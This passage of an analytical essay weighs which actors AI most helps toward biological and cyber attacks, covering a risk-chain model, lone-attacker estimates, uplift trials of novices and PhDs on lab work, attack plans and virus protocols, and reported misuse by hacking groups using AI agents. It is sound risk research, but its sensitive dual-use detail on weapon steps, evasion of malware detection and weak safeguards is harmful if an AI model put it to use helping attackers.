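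Mauroni asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would use an AI model to develop a novel biological weapon when familiar agents such as anthrax and plague would do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) also thought states unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Terrorists and lone attackers, by contrast, have tried to launch them. A state could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider would see how it was used.

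But a state may use a provider's model even if it does not need it. Commercial models are convenient, and state hackers already use them, according to incident reports. Each account that a state's officers open also gives the provider the data that Hersman and Nelson say governments lack. Many states are also less capable than Russia, and Hersman expects that models will soon be close to giving substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

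The reply fails for a state that avoids commercial services altogether. Neither customer verification nor capability restriction can reach such a state; only intelligence agencies can. Mauroni would rather rely on those agencies anyway, and considers it much easier to gather intelligence on the people behind a threat, and act against them, than to regulate AI. Mauroni therefore also places the risk in the actor, but gives the work to governments instead of companies. Mauroni doubts that the partnerships Hersman and Nelson want will ever form. Without those partnerships, a provider has to identify a foreign intelligence officer from a name, a payment card and a list of prompts.

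## Many weak actors or a few strong ones: a model of the trade-off

Trained attackers are rare, but untrained ones could be plentiful. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, uses a small mathematical model to examine whether numbers can make up for a lack of skill, comparing biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. Nelson later co-wrote the complaint that AI companies are preoccupied with lone virus terrorists.

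### The risk chain

In the model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, and failing at any of them ends the attempt. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) applies the same chain to AI and lists six steps for a biological weapon: forming the intent to do harm, making a plan, obtaining the biological data, creating the pathogen, testing it and releasing it.

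Sandberg and Nelson assume that actors' power, roughly their skill and resources, follows a power law. The number of actors falls by the same factor each time power doubles, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. They also assume that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty.

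A simple pair of formulas with these properties is

$$n(x) = A\,x^{-a}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{x^k}{x^k + c^k}.$$

Here $n(x)$ is the number of actors with power between $x$ and $2x$, and $s(x)$ is their chance of passing one step. The constant $A$ sets the overall number of actors, $a$ sets how quickly they thin out as power rises, and $k$ sets how steeply success climbs. An actor with power $c$ has an even chance at each step. If the steps are independent and there are $N$ of them, the expected number of successful attacks from that band of actors is

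$$n(x)\,s(x)^N.$$

For actors much weaker than $c$, this product is roughly proportional to $x^{kN-a}$. If $kN$ is greater than $a$, stronger actors produce more attacks even though there are fewer of them, until their success rate rises too slowly to offset their falling numbers. If $kN$ is smaller than $a$, the weakest actors produce the most. Suppose $a = 2$ and $k = 1$, so that each doubling of power leaves a quarter as many actors. With one or two steps, the weakest actors are the most likely attackers. With three steps, the most likely attacker's power is about half of $c$, and with six steps it is about twice $c$.

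Sandberg and Nelson's main finding is that if an attack did happen, it would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits every actor. These findings concern who would be responsible for an attack, not how likely an attack is.

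### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000,000 weak actors and 10 strong ones each attempt an attack. A weak actor passes each step with probability 0.1, and a strong one with probability 0.9. If an attack has $N$ steps and each actor in a group of $n$ passes each step with probability $s$, the group's expected number of successful attacks is $n \times s^N$.

| Situation | Attacks by the weak | Attacks by the strong |
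|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 1,000 | about 7 |
| Six steps | 1 | about 5 |
| Six steps, and AI doubles the weak actors' chance at every step | 64 | about 5 |
| Six steps, and AI doubles it at five of them | 32 | about 5 |

Weak actors are by far the larger danger when the chain has three steps, and they remain the larger danger at five, but strong actors overtake them at six. AI can reverse that six-step result without making anyone an expert. A weak actor whose chance of success at each step has doubled still fails four times out of five, but the chance of completing all six steps is 64 times higher. Strong actors have little to gain, because even perfect help would raise their total only to 10.

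Weak actors gain more when a model does a step for them than when it makes the step easier. If a model took over one of the six steps completely, they would carry out 10 attacks instead of 1, whereas doubling their chance of success at that step alone would raise the number to 2.

If AI leaves one step untouched, the weak actors' total halves, from 64 to 32, but is still well above the strong actors' total. A bottleneck has to be much harder than the other steps to change the outcome. If the weak actors had a one in 10,000 chance of completing the step that AI could not help with, their expected total would be about 0.03. The strong actors would carry out about three attacks even if they failed at that step half the time. AI would still have multiplied the danger from the weak actors by 32, but such an increase can mean very little when the starting point is close to zero.

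People who hold the capability view and people who hold the actor view could both accept this arithmetic. Those who hold the capability view might think the chain is short or that AI helps with all of it, while those who hold the actor view might think it is long or includes a step no chatbot can make easier. They would then disagree about biology and what models can do, which evidence could in principle settle.

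There is little evidence on individual steps. *Towards Risk Analysis* rates creating and testing the pathogen as the steps least likely to succeed, release as somewhat easier, and the earlier steps as easy. On that rating, help with planning matters less than help with lab work. But the ratings are rough expert judgement, and the paper states that the data needed to estimate probabilities for the steps do not exist. It also assumed in 2024 that AI could not yet reliably replace a whole step, an assumption that needs regular checking.

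Averages can mislead here as well. Suppose that half of the million weak actors have a 0.2 chance at each step and the other half have no chance at all. The average is still 0.1, but the expected number of attacks over six steps is 32 instead of 1. A few relatively able people can account for nearly all the danger from a group that looks incapable on average. This is one reason to worry about Zhang's sub-experts.

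The chain also measures the number of attacks rather than the number of deaths. A more lethal strain may be harder to obtain, as *Towards Risk Analysis* points out, and it may provoke a stronger public health response that limits the damage. So an attacker who completes a harder chain does not necessarily kill more people.

### Counting heads

Some people in online discussions of AI and biology make a cruder argument. They assume that one person in a million would kill millions if given the chance. The United States has roughly 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs, so it would have about 300 dangerous members of the public and an average of 0.2 dangerous biologists. They conclude that developers should worry more about helping novices than about helping experts.

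The argument is a useful reminder that small probabilities add up across a large population. But the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the argument applies it equally to both groups, although GovAI's Righetti thinks laboratory biologists are more likely to try. The argument also equates wanting to kill with trying to, and most people who want to kill presumably never get as far as buying equipment.

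The gap in the chance of success is bigger. With the step probabilities from the worked example, the 300 novices would produce 0.3 expected attacks over three steps, against 0.15 from the biologists. Over six steps, the novices would produce 0.0003 and the biologists about 0.1, some 350 times as many. Which group poses the greater risk therefore depends on the number of steps, even though novices outnumber biologists 1,500 to one. The expected number of such biologists is only 0.2, but if the FBI was right about Ivins, the United States has already had one.

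*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion based on technology instead of headcounts. Its author thinks past bioterrorism was weak mostly because of technical limits, and expects many people and groups to want to cause a catastrophe once the means are widely available. The author therefore places most of the risk with attackers outside governments, but describes the post's figures as based on "vibes and heuristics".

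The post's author also thinks a government is unlikely to release a catastrophic pathogen on purpose, and attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidents and unauthorised releases. The risk chain misses this danger, because a state with every skill on the chain could cause an epidemic through a leak without ever intending to release a pathogen. Ranking actors by power is therefore of little use for judging it.

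### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

GovAI's model is more useful than the headcount because readers can dispute its inputs one at a time. Righetti counts only people with enough money to buy the equipment. The attackers are individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means a disease that spreads between people and kills more than 10,000 of them within three years.

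These are Righetti's central inputs for today and for a scenario in which AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan the attack. The last column is the product of the others, before accounting for arrests or failed releases.

| Group | People with the means | Could make the virus: today, with AI | Would try each year, per million: today, with AI | Skilled attempts a year: today, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
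| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.009, 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.006, 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.002, 0.040 |

On these figures, PhDs would account for just over half of skilled attempts today and about a tenth in the AI scenario, while the graduates' share would rise from about a third to about 70%. This is the crossover Sandberg and Nelson describe, in which trained people have the largest share while the work is hard and larger groups overtake them as it gets easier.

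The crossover could also come well before AI raised the graduates' success rate to 11%. Even if graduates' willingness to attack did not increase, they would pose as much danger as the PhDs once about 3% of them could make the virus, assuming AI had still doubled the PhDs' success rate. Righetti puts today's figure at 1% but acknowledges that experts disagree about it. Experts also disagree about how many people would try. If PhDs were no more willing than graduates, the graduates would already pose much more danger. So the model gives only weak support to the belief that trained people are the larger danger today, at least among lone attackers.

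Persistence has the opposite effect. To estimate how many people would succeed, Righetti had to judge how long they would keep trying. He looked at bomb plots, records of terrorists' preparations and a survey of experts and forecasters, and checked the result against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Together, these sources suggest that the number of people still trying roughly halves each time the required time doubles, a pattern Klempner also proposes. Of the attackers who put in a month, about 16% would last six months and 4% would last two years. An AI model that helped only the most patient would barely raise a group's success rate, because most people would already have quit. To raise it more, the model would have to get impatient people through difficult laboratory work in a few months.

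Righetti's estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic are very uncertain. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for today's estimate of 0.15%, and 0.15% to 13% for the 1% estimate in the AI scenario. Expected deaths per year rise from 2,000 today to 14,000 in the AI scenario, and to 50,000 if AI also helps attackers find a suitable new virus. These are averages over many possible futures, in which nearly every year has no deaths but a rare epidemic might kill 2.5 million people.

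Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read Righetti's analysis.

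Even the central increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year would matter for policy. Righetti values those deaths at about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the model covers only lone attackers, so it cannot show whether they are more dangerous than a state.

### One very hard step

The experts whom Righetti interviewed did not think that any single technical step blocks every attempt today. Many compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes but an attacker has to find a way through them all. Montague's 2023 paper, *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues instead that one step, finding out whether a new organism will spread in the real world, is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it.

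Montague, who works on health security at Johns Hopkins University, is concerned with engineered organisms that could cause a global catastrophe. Such an organism would have to spread widely by itself and be unfamiliar to the people fighting it. But it would then also be unfamiliar to its designer, who cannot calculate from its genes how it will spread. Spread depends mostly on the hosts and how they behave. Humans have about 27,000 genes, compared with about 25 in the virus that causes COVID-19, and people affect its spread by staying at home when they feel ill.

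The designer would therefore have to test it. Caged animals are a poor guide to how people infect one another, and each change to the design would require more testing. Releasing prototypes would hardly help, because the authorities could also see any obvious effects, and tracking subtle ones would be expensive. Montague concludes that only deliberate and well-resourced actors could manage this, and that AI does not change that, because the designer lacks real-world data rather than intelligence. States mostly have easier ways to make war, so Montague worries most about ideological organisations the size of Aum Shinrikyo.

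Much of this argument is persuasive for a truly new organism, but its numbers are not. Montague gives no calculation for the claim about tens of millions, and the ratio of human genes to viral genes does not measure how much each contributes to an epidemic. The argument is also weaker for an attacker who copies a virus that has already spread among people. Montague replies that known diseases are less dangerous because doctors have vaccines, tests and experience with them. That is true of smallpox, but a less dangerous disease can still kill a great many people, and Righetti's threshold for an epidemic is only 10,000.

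Montague presents the argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who, in Montague's summary, found that weak actors collectively pose most of the danger. The main result in the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More* is nearly the opposite, that the perpetrator is likely to be powerful. Weak actors overtake strong ones only as the number of steps falls. Montague may have had that condition in mind, believing that modern biotechnology had already made the early steps easy. But the summary omits the condition and would mislead anyone who relied on it about the 2020 paper. Montague's own conclusion is close to what the original model predicts for a chain with one exceptionally hard step.

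In Righetti's terms, the dispute is largely about the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. He puts it at 20%, with a range from 10% to 40%, and admits that there is little evidence for this estimate. If the true figure were 0.02%, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would fall from 1% to 0.001%, even with the same number of graduates able to make viruses. Righetti also notes that an attacker might pick a published strain that doesn't spread because people are already immune.

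Montague sees little security benefit in controlling access to the tools for designing and building organisms, since anyone who can afford to test how a pathogen spreads can also get around the controls. Montague would rather have intelligence agencies look for the money, facilities and environmental traces that such testing involves. Farms may be an exception, because fields of identical crops resemble a laboratory and make an organism's spread much easier to test. For human diseases, the case for relaxing controls depends entirely on how difficult this testing is, which nobody has measured.

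## How much AI helps novices and experts: the trials

Nobody can safely measure how an engineered virus would spread among people, but researchers can measure how much AI helps with earlier steps, such as planning and laboratory work. They do this with uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others with only the internet. Researchers need trials of beginners to test the capability view, and trials of both beginners and trained people to test the actor view. The best evidence so far is about beginners.

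### Beginners in a real laboratory

The largest trial in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 novices, whom *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* defines as people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were probably better prepared than the average person. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, also built GovAI's model of lone attackers.

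Participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks: measuring small volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers treated the cell, DNA and virus tasks as the core because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were given goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

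Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Almost everyone failed. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6%).

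AI users did somewhat better on most individual tasks. 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and on average they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. But that comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, which can upset the balance between groups that random assignment creates.

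The main result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tasks turned out to be much harder than anyone expected. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With only nine successes in total, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

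The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have cut success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it, though they estimated a probability of about 86% that it helped at all. The upper limit is the most useful number because it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models transformed what beginners could do in the lab. A 1.42-fold gain at each of six independent steps would multiply the chance of completing all six by about eight, but the trial gives little sign of gains building up like that, because the estimated gain for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32-fold.

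AI most clearly helped people make partial progress. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step except the last one in assembling DNA. They put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Partial progress does not produce a virus, but it could keep some would-be attackers trying if Klempner and Righetti are right that most give up.

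Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the stages separately instead of carrying out one complete project. The tasks were therefore easier than a real project, which makes the low completion rates reassuring, but the trial did not measure whether AI helps with the parts it left out.

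### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported a much larger effect. Their participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used eight sets of tasks that need only a computer, including questions about virology and molecular biology and longer exercises in design and programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with AI could use several leading models from the first half of 2025 and compare the answers.

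The samples were small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Having the same people work both with and without AI removes differences in ability between the groups, but answering more questions doesn't make the sample larger than ten people.

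The headline figure is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. This is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the accuracies themselves. Without AI, participants answered about 5% of questions correctly, so their odds were 0.05 to 0.95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 and converting back gives

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1+0.22} \approx 0.18.$$

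That is close to the 17% the researchers report for people with AI, so accuracy rose about three and a half times. This is still a large gain, but people with AI got most questions wrong.

For four of the task sets, the researchers also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three. In virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. On questions about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without, while experts scored 31%. In molecular biology, experts scored higher, with 33% compared with 25% for novices with AI.

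These comparisons are slightly unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. More importantly, the experts had no AI, whereas a real attacker with a doctorate would have access to the same chatbots as anyone else. The study can show that a novice with a model outscores an expert without one, but not how far ahead an expert with a model would be.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology exercise, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect this turned a search for information into a reading task. If so, part of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding the right source. The result is shaky, though, because some models refused to help with this exercise and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

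Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, because nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past them. A lack of complaints is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially when many of the tasks were exam questions, but it does suggest that refusals rarely interfered with this kind of work in 2025.

### Why both results can be right

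The kind of task probably explains most of the difference. A model can answer multiple-choice questions without human help, and the best models outscored the participants who were using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. A beginner could do well by copying the model's answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The user's own ability, $U$ in the function $f(U, M, R)$, hardly matters on such a task. In a laboratory, however, a person has to grow the cells, and a chatbot can't do that for them.

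The laboratory trial fits the usual explanation for failures at the bench, a lack of tacit knowledge, less neatly than people tend to assume. The popularity of YouTube supports that explanation, because a video can show what healthy cells look like. However, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it takes sterile technique and a trained eye. Growing cells also showed the clearest gain from AI. The models helped much less with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are mistakes of information, which better models could correct without users becoming more skilled with their hands.

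Participants also left some of the available help unused. In the laboratory, 40% of people with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and the heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants in both trials fell short at elicitation, the skill of getting a model's best work out of it, so poor elicitation does little to explain why the results differ. But both trials may underestimate what a beginner who was good with AI could do.

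Chance could also account for some of the gap. The laboratory trial's range extends up to a gain of 2.62 times, and the computer study's range starts at an increase in accuracy of about 2.4 times, so the two overlap slightly. Still, the central estimates are far apart, and it would be surprising if a larger laboratory trial had found an effect as big as the one on test questions.

Newer models have made both trials somewhat out of date. Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the last week of the laboratory trial, scored 43% on the virology troubleshooting test, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a slightly revised version in September 2026. But Opus 4.1 already scored almost twice as high as the experts, and most beginners with models of that generation still couldn't complete the core tasks. A higher test score is therefore a poor guide to how many more beginners would succeed now.

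### Planning an attack on paper

The first controlled trials gave little sign that AI helps beginners a great deal when they plan an attack on paper, as it should if the difference were simply one between computers and laboratories. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had 15 small teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between teams with language models from summer 2023 and teams without. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 that year, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, found gains in accuracy of 0.88 points out of 10 for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students, neither statistically significant.

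Anthropic got a stronger result in 2025, when it tested Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift notable and say it was one reason Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, but they object that such groups are extremely small.

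Amazon has since run a far larger trial. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model on 527 people, each of whom planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological groups had usually taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. They planned on behalf of a fictional lone attacker with $7,500, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were made with the model.

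The design separates two kinds of help. Some participants used the model from the beginning, while others wrote a plan with ordinary internet search and improved it with the model on a second day. Amazon counted uplift as material only if a quality measure rose significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, in both comparisons. By that rule, the model gave material uplift in radiological weapons but not in biology, chemistry or nuclear smuggling. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters and reported that the model fell below the threshold when retested.

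The rule is strict, so a model could give real help and still not meet it. In chemistry, for example, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but not their science. The biology result is hard to explain by the rule's strictness alone, because graders still thought the plans written with the model would mostly fail. By the lower of their two average estimates, those plans had a 7% chance of delivering a weapon, though the graders judged that 19% of the plans contained instruction at the level of an expert teacher.

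So a beginner can receive expert instruction and still produce a bad plan. The gains on test questions did not carry over, perhaps because a test question has an answer that a model may be able to supply, while a plan has many parts that all have to work, and nobody tells the planner which ones are wrong. The variation between weapons also supports Hersman and Nelson's call for separate tests, since a company that tested only biology would have missed the radiological result.

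### Trained biologists

Anthropic has run several trials with people with doctorates. For Claude Opus 4.5, it asked PhD-level experts to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Ten had the model and 11 had only the internet. Those with the model averaged 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's score. In earlier trials the ratio was 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, although participants had less time with Opus 4 than with Opus 4.5.

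A score twice as high does not mean twice the chance of success, because a single critical failure would ruin the work. Graders also looked for 18 such failures, and protocols written with Opus 4.5 contained 5.8 of them on average. The model brought trained biologists much closer to the level of danger $D$ described earlier, but it did not take the typical participant past it.

Results from such small groups are also unsteady. Protocols written with the next model, Opus 4.6, were worse, averaging a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures, though those participants had three days instead of four. The Opus 4.6 system card also lists the Opus 4.5 group's average as 0.61 instead of the 0.668 first published. If the control group's score did not change, the 1.97 figure would fall to about 1.8.

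Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve biologists used the model and six used only the internet. The participants had doctorate-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence. Those with the model wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, averaging 4.3 critical failures per protocol. The best protocol had two, so none would have worked.

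For Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided in advance that an average below 4.5 would be an important signal. By the time it tested Opus 4.6, it had consulted experts and lowered the threshold to 1.8, because it thought the stricter figure better represented the obstacles people meet in a laboratory. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 fatal mistakes would have met the old threshold but not the new one. The change is sensible because a protocol with four fatal mistakes is useless as it stands. But a biologist who can find and fix mistakes is better off with four than with eight, and the new threshold doesn't capture that improvement.

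Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself five times. Those attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. In writing the protocol, then, a doctorate added little to what the model could do alone, much as beginners had added little on the test questions. This counts against the idea that trained users always get more out of a model, but it doesn't show that the same holds in the laboratory, where a trained person might notice a failed step and correct it.

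Anthropic gave 20 molecular biology PhDs up to 20 hours to devise new biological workflows, which is a different problem from writing up a known method. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those without, but graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Results with Opus 4.6 were not significantly better than with Opus 4.5.

### Does expertise make the help better?

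None of these trials compares beginners and experts on the same task with a recent model. The closest comparison is an exercise Anthropic ran with Mythos 5, in which six teams designed a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility.

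Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and the result was less dramatic. The specialists did slightly better, mostly because they noticed technical details the model had missed, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Every team in both exercises had AI, so neither exercise measured uplift directly, though seven of nine participants in the later one said they could not have completed the task without the model.

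These exercises suggest that a model can replace much of a specialist's knowledge for someone who already has a doctorate in a neighbouring field and has an expert operating the model. This is a serious finding about Zhang's sub-experts, but it gives no evidence that a model can do the same for people with no training, because none took part.

Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic found that users with more scientific expertise got more capability out of the model in chemistry. Non-experts also did significantly better than a control group with only the internet.

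Both observations could be true of the same person. A microbiologist who asks about plant disease has a lot to learn, but also enough training to ask good questions and doubt a strange answer. A novice has even more to learn but is less able to check the answers, while a world expert can check everything but needs little help. If this is right, uplift should be greatest for people between these two levels of expertise. Anthropic reports a small piece of evidence for this. Scientists on its staff who tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1 found they had to use their expertise to get useful answers, though graders still rated their plans only marginally feasible.

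These findings warrant only limited confidence. MCNAIR, which agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1, estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in that model's human-run tests. It also criticised Anthropic for not asking outsiders to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities. Anthropic designs the tests, sets the thresholds and decides what to publish, and it has a commercial interest in the results.

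In cybersecurity, developers often test the model without human participants. Anthropic is concerned about unsophisticated attackers, experts and states, but it tested Opus 4.5 by having the model solve hacking puzzles by itself. The company suggests that models could help beginners who struggle to interpret scanner output and experts who are putting together complicated attacks. Puzzle scores measure $M$, what the model can do, so we can't use them to determine which of those groups would gain more.

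### Who has taken part, and where

The table sets out the main trials that had a comparison group without AI. Sample sizes include that group.

| Skill | Setting | Sample | AI tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Physical laboratory | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without; about 1.4-fold gain on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Novices | Computer: test questions and design tasks | 57 | Leading models of early to mid-2025 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
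| Novices | Computer: attack plans | 527, of whom 139 in biology | Unreleased Amazon model | No material uplift in biology; some for radiological weapons |
| Students and biology PhDs | Computer: attack plans | 100 | GPT-4 | Small gains, larger for the PhDs but not significant |
| Biology PhDs | Computer: virus protocol | 21 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 times the control group's score |
| Biology PhDs | Computer: virus protocol | 18 | Claude Mythos Preview | Significantly better protocols, with 4.3 critical failures out of 18 |
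| Molecular biology PhDs | Computer: new workflows | 20 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About twice the control group's score |
| Trained biologists | Physical laboratory | None | None | Unknown |

The last row is empty because none of these trials put trained biologists in a physical laboratory, the combination for which the actor view most needs evidence. Trained people already have some of the practical skill that a chatbot cannot supply, and they can catch some of its errors, so AI might help them more in the laboratory than it helped the beginners in Cambridge. It might also help them less, if they already know most of what it would tell them.

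Experts are expensive and hard to recruit for eight weeks, which is probably partly why researchers have neglected them. But a trial with trained people could use the same harmless virus, and it would be more likely to detect an effect than one with beginners because more participants would succeed. If 40% of the control group could complete the work, instead of 6.6%, a trial of the same size would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, compared with 36% for the trial with beginners.

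## Who has misused deployed AI systems, and what they gained

Evidence about people who intend harm comes mostly from AI companies and security agencies, which publish accounts of the misuse they catch. These accounts cover the states and criminals left out of uplift trials, whose volunteers mean no harm.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account, covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons procurement, biological research and the copying of Claude. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical.

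Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, which roughly mean how fast an attacker works, how many victims the attacker can handle, and how far an attack reaches into each one. Anthropic can see much of what an attacker did with AI, but real attacks have no control group, so it has to estimate what the attacker could have done alone. It usually does this by comparing the attack with past ones. For example, it concludes that the same campaigns would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. Nobody has tested that judgement, though people who study attackers professionally are well placed to make it.

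### Spies, students, criminals and one activist

Four of the hacking cases show the range of people involved.

| Actor | Who they were, according to Anthropic | Reach | Some of what they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Probably Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components |
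| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Several people, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Students' personal data from an education company |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Criminals who steal data and demand payment | Many companies, with about 200 more exposed through a single supplier | More than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
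| French-speaking hacktivist | One person with political motives | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | About 140,000 records, some giving people's political opinions |

The gain in speed is clearest among the criminals. In one breach, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate took login data belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents, which carry out many steps without supervision, did nearly all the work. The Russian group used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it whenever they did. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond.

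The hacktivist is the best example of scale. In the spring of 2026, this one person attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, then built a search engine that anyone could use to look up, by name, people linked to a political movement. It held tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data.

The Changsha group stands out for the depth of its work. It kept AI agents searching for software flaws while its members were away, and one line of research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product, though Anthropic does not report that it used those flaws against a victim.

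People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so how much an attacker automates is a poor guide to the harm done. Anthropic also found that the operations relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and other familiar weaknesses. None depended on a wholly new kind of attack, but the amount of labour each attacker needed had changed.

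Outside hacking, misusers sometimes gained much less from AI's labour. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most attracted few real readers. The propaganda campaigns that reached the widest real audiences were those that state media broadcast. AI had made the writing easy, but distribution remained the hard step in the risk chain, and states already had radio and television stations.

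### Whether skill still gives an attacker away

Anthropic now thinks that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because the hacktivist, the criminals and the Russian spies all worked in similar ways. Investigators used to treat custom tools and many simultaneous victims as signs of a well-resourced group, often a state. Anthropic considers intent the main remaining difference between state and non-state attackers.

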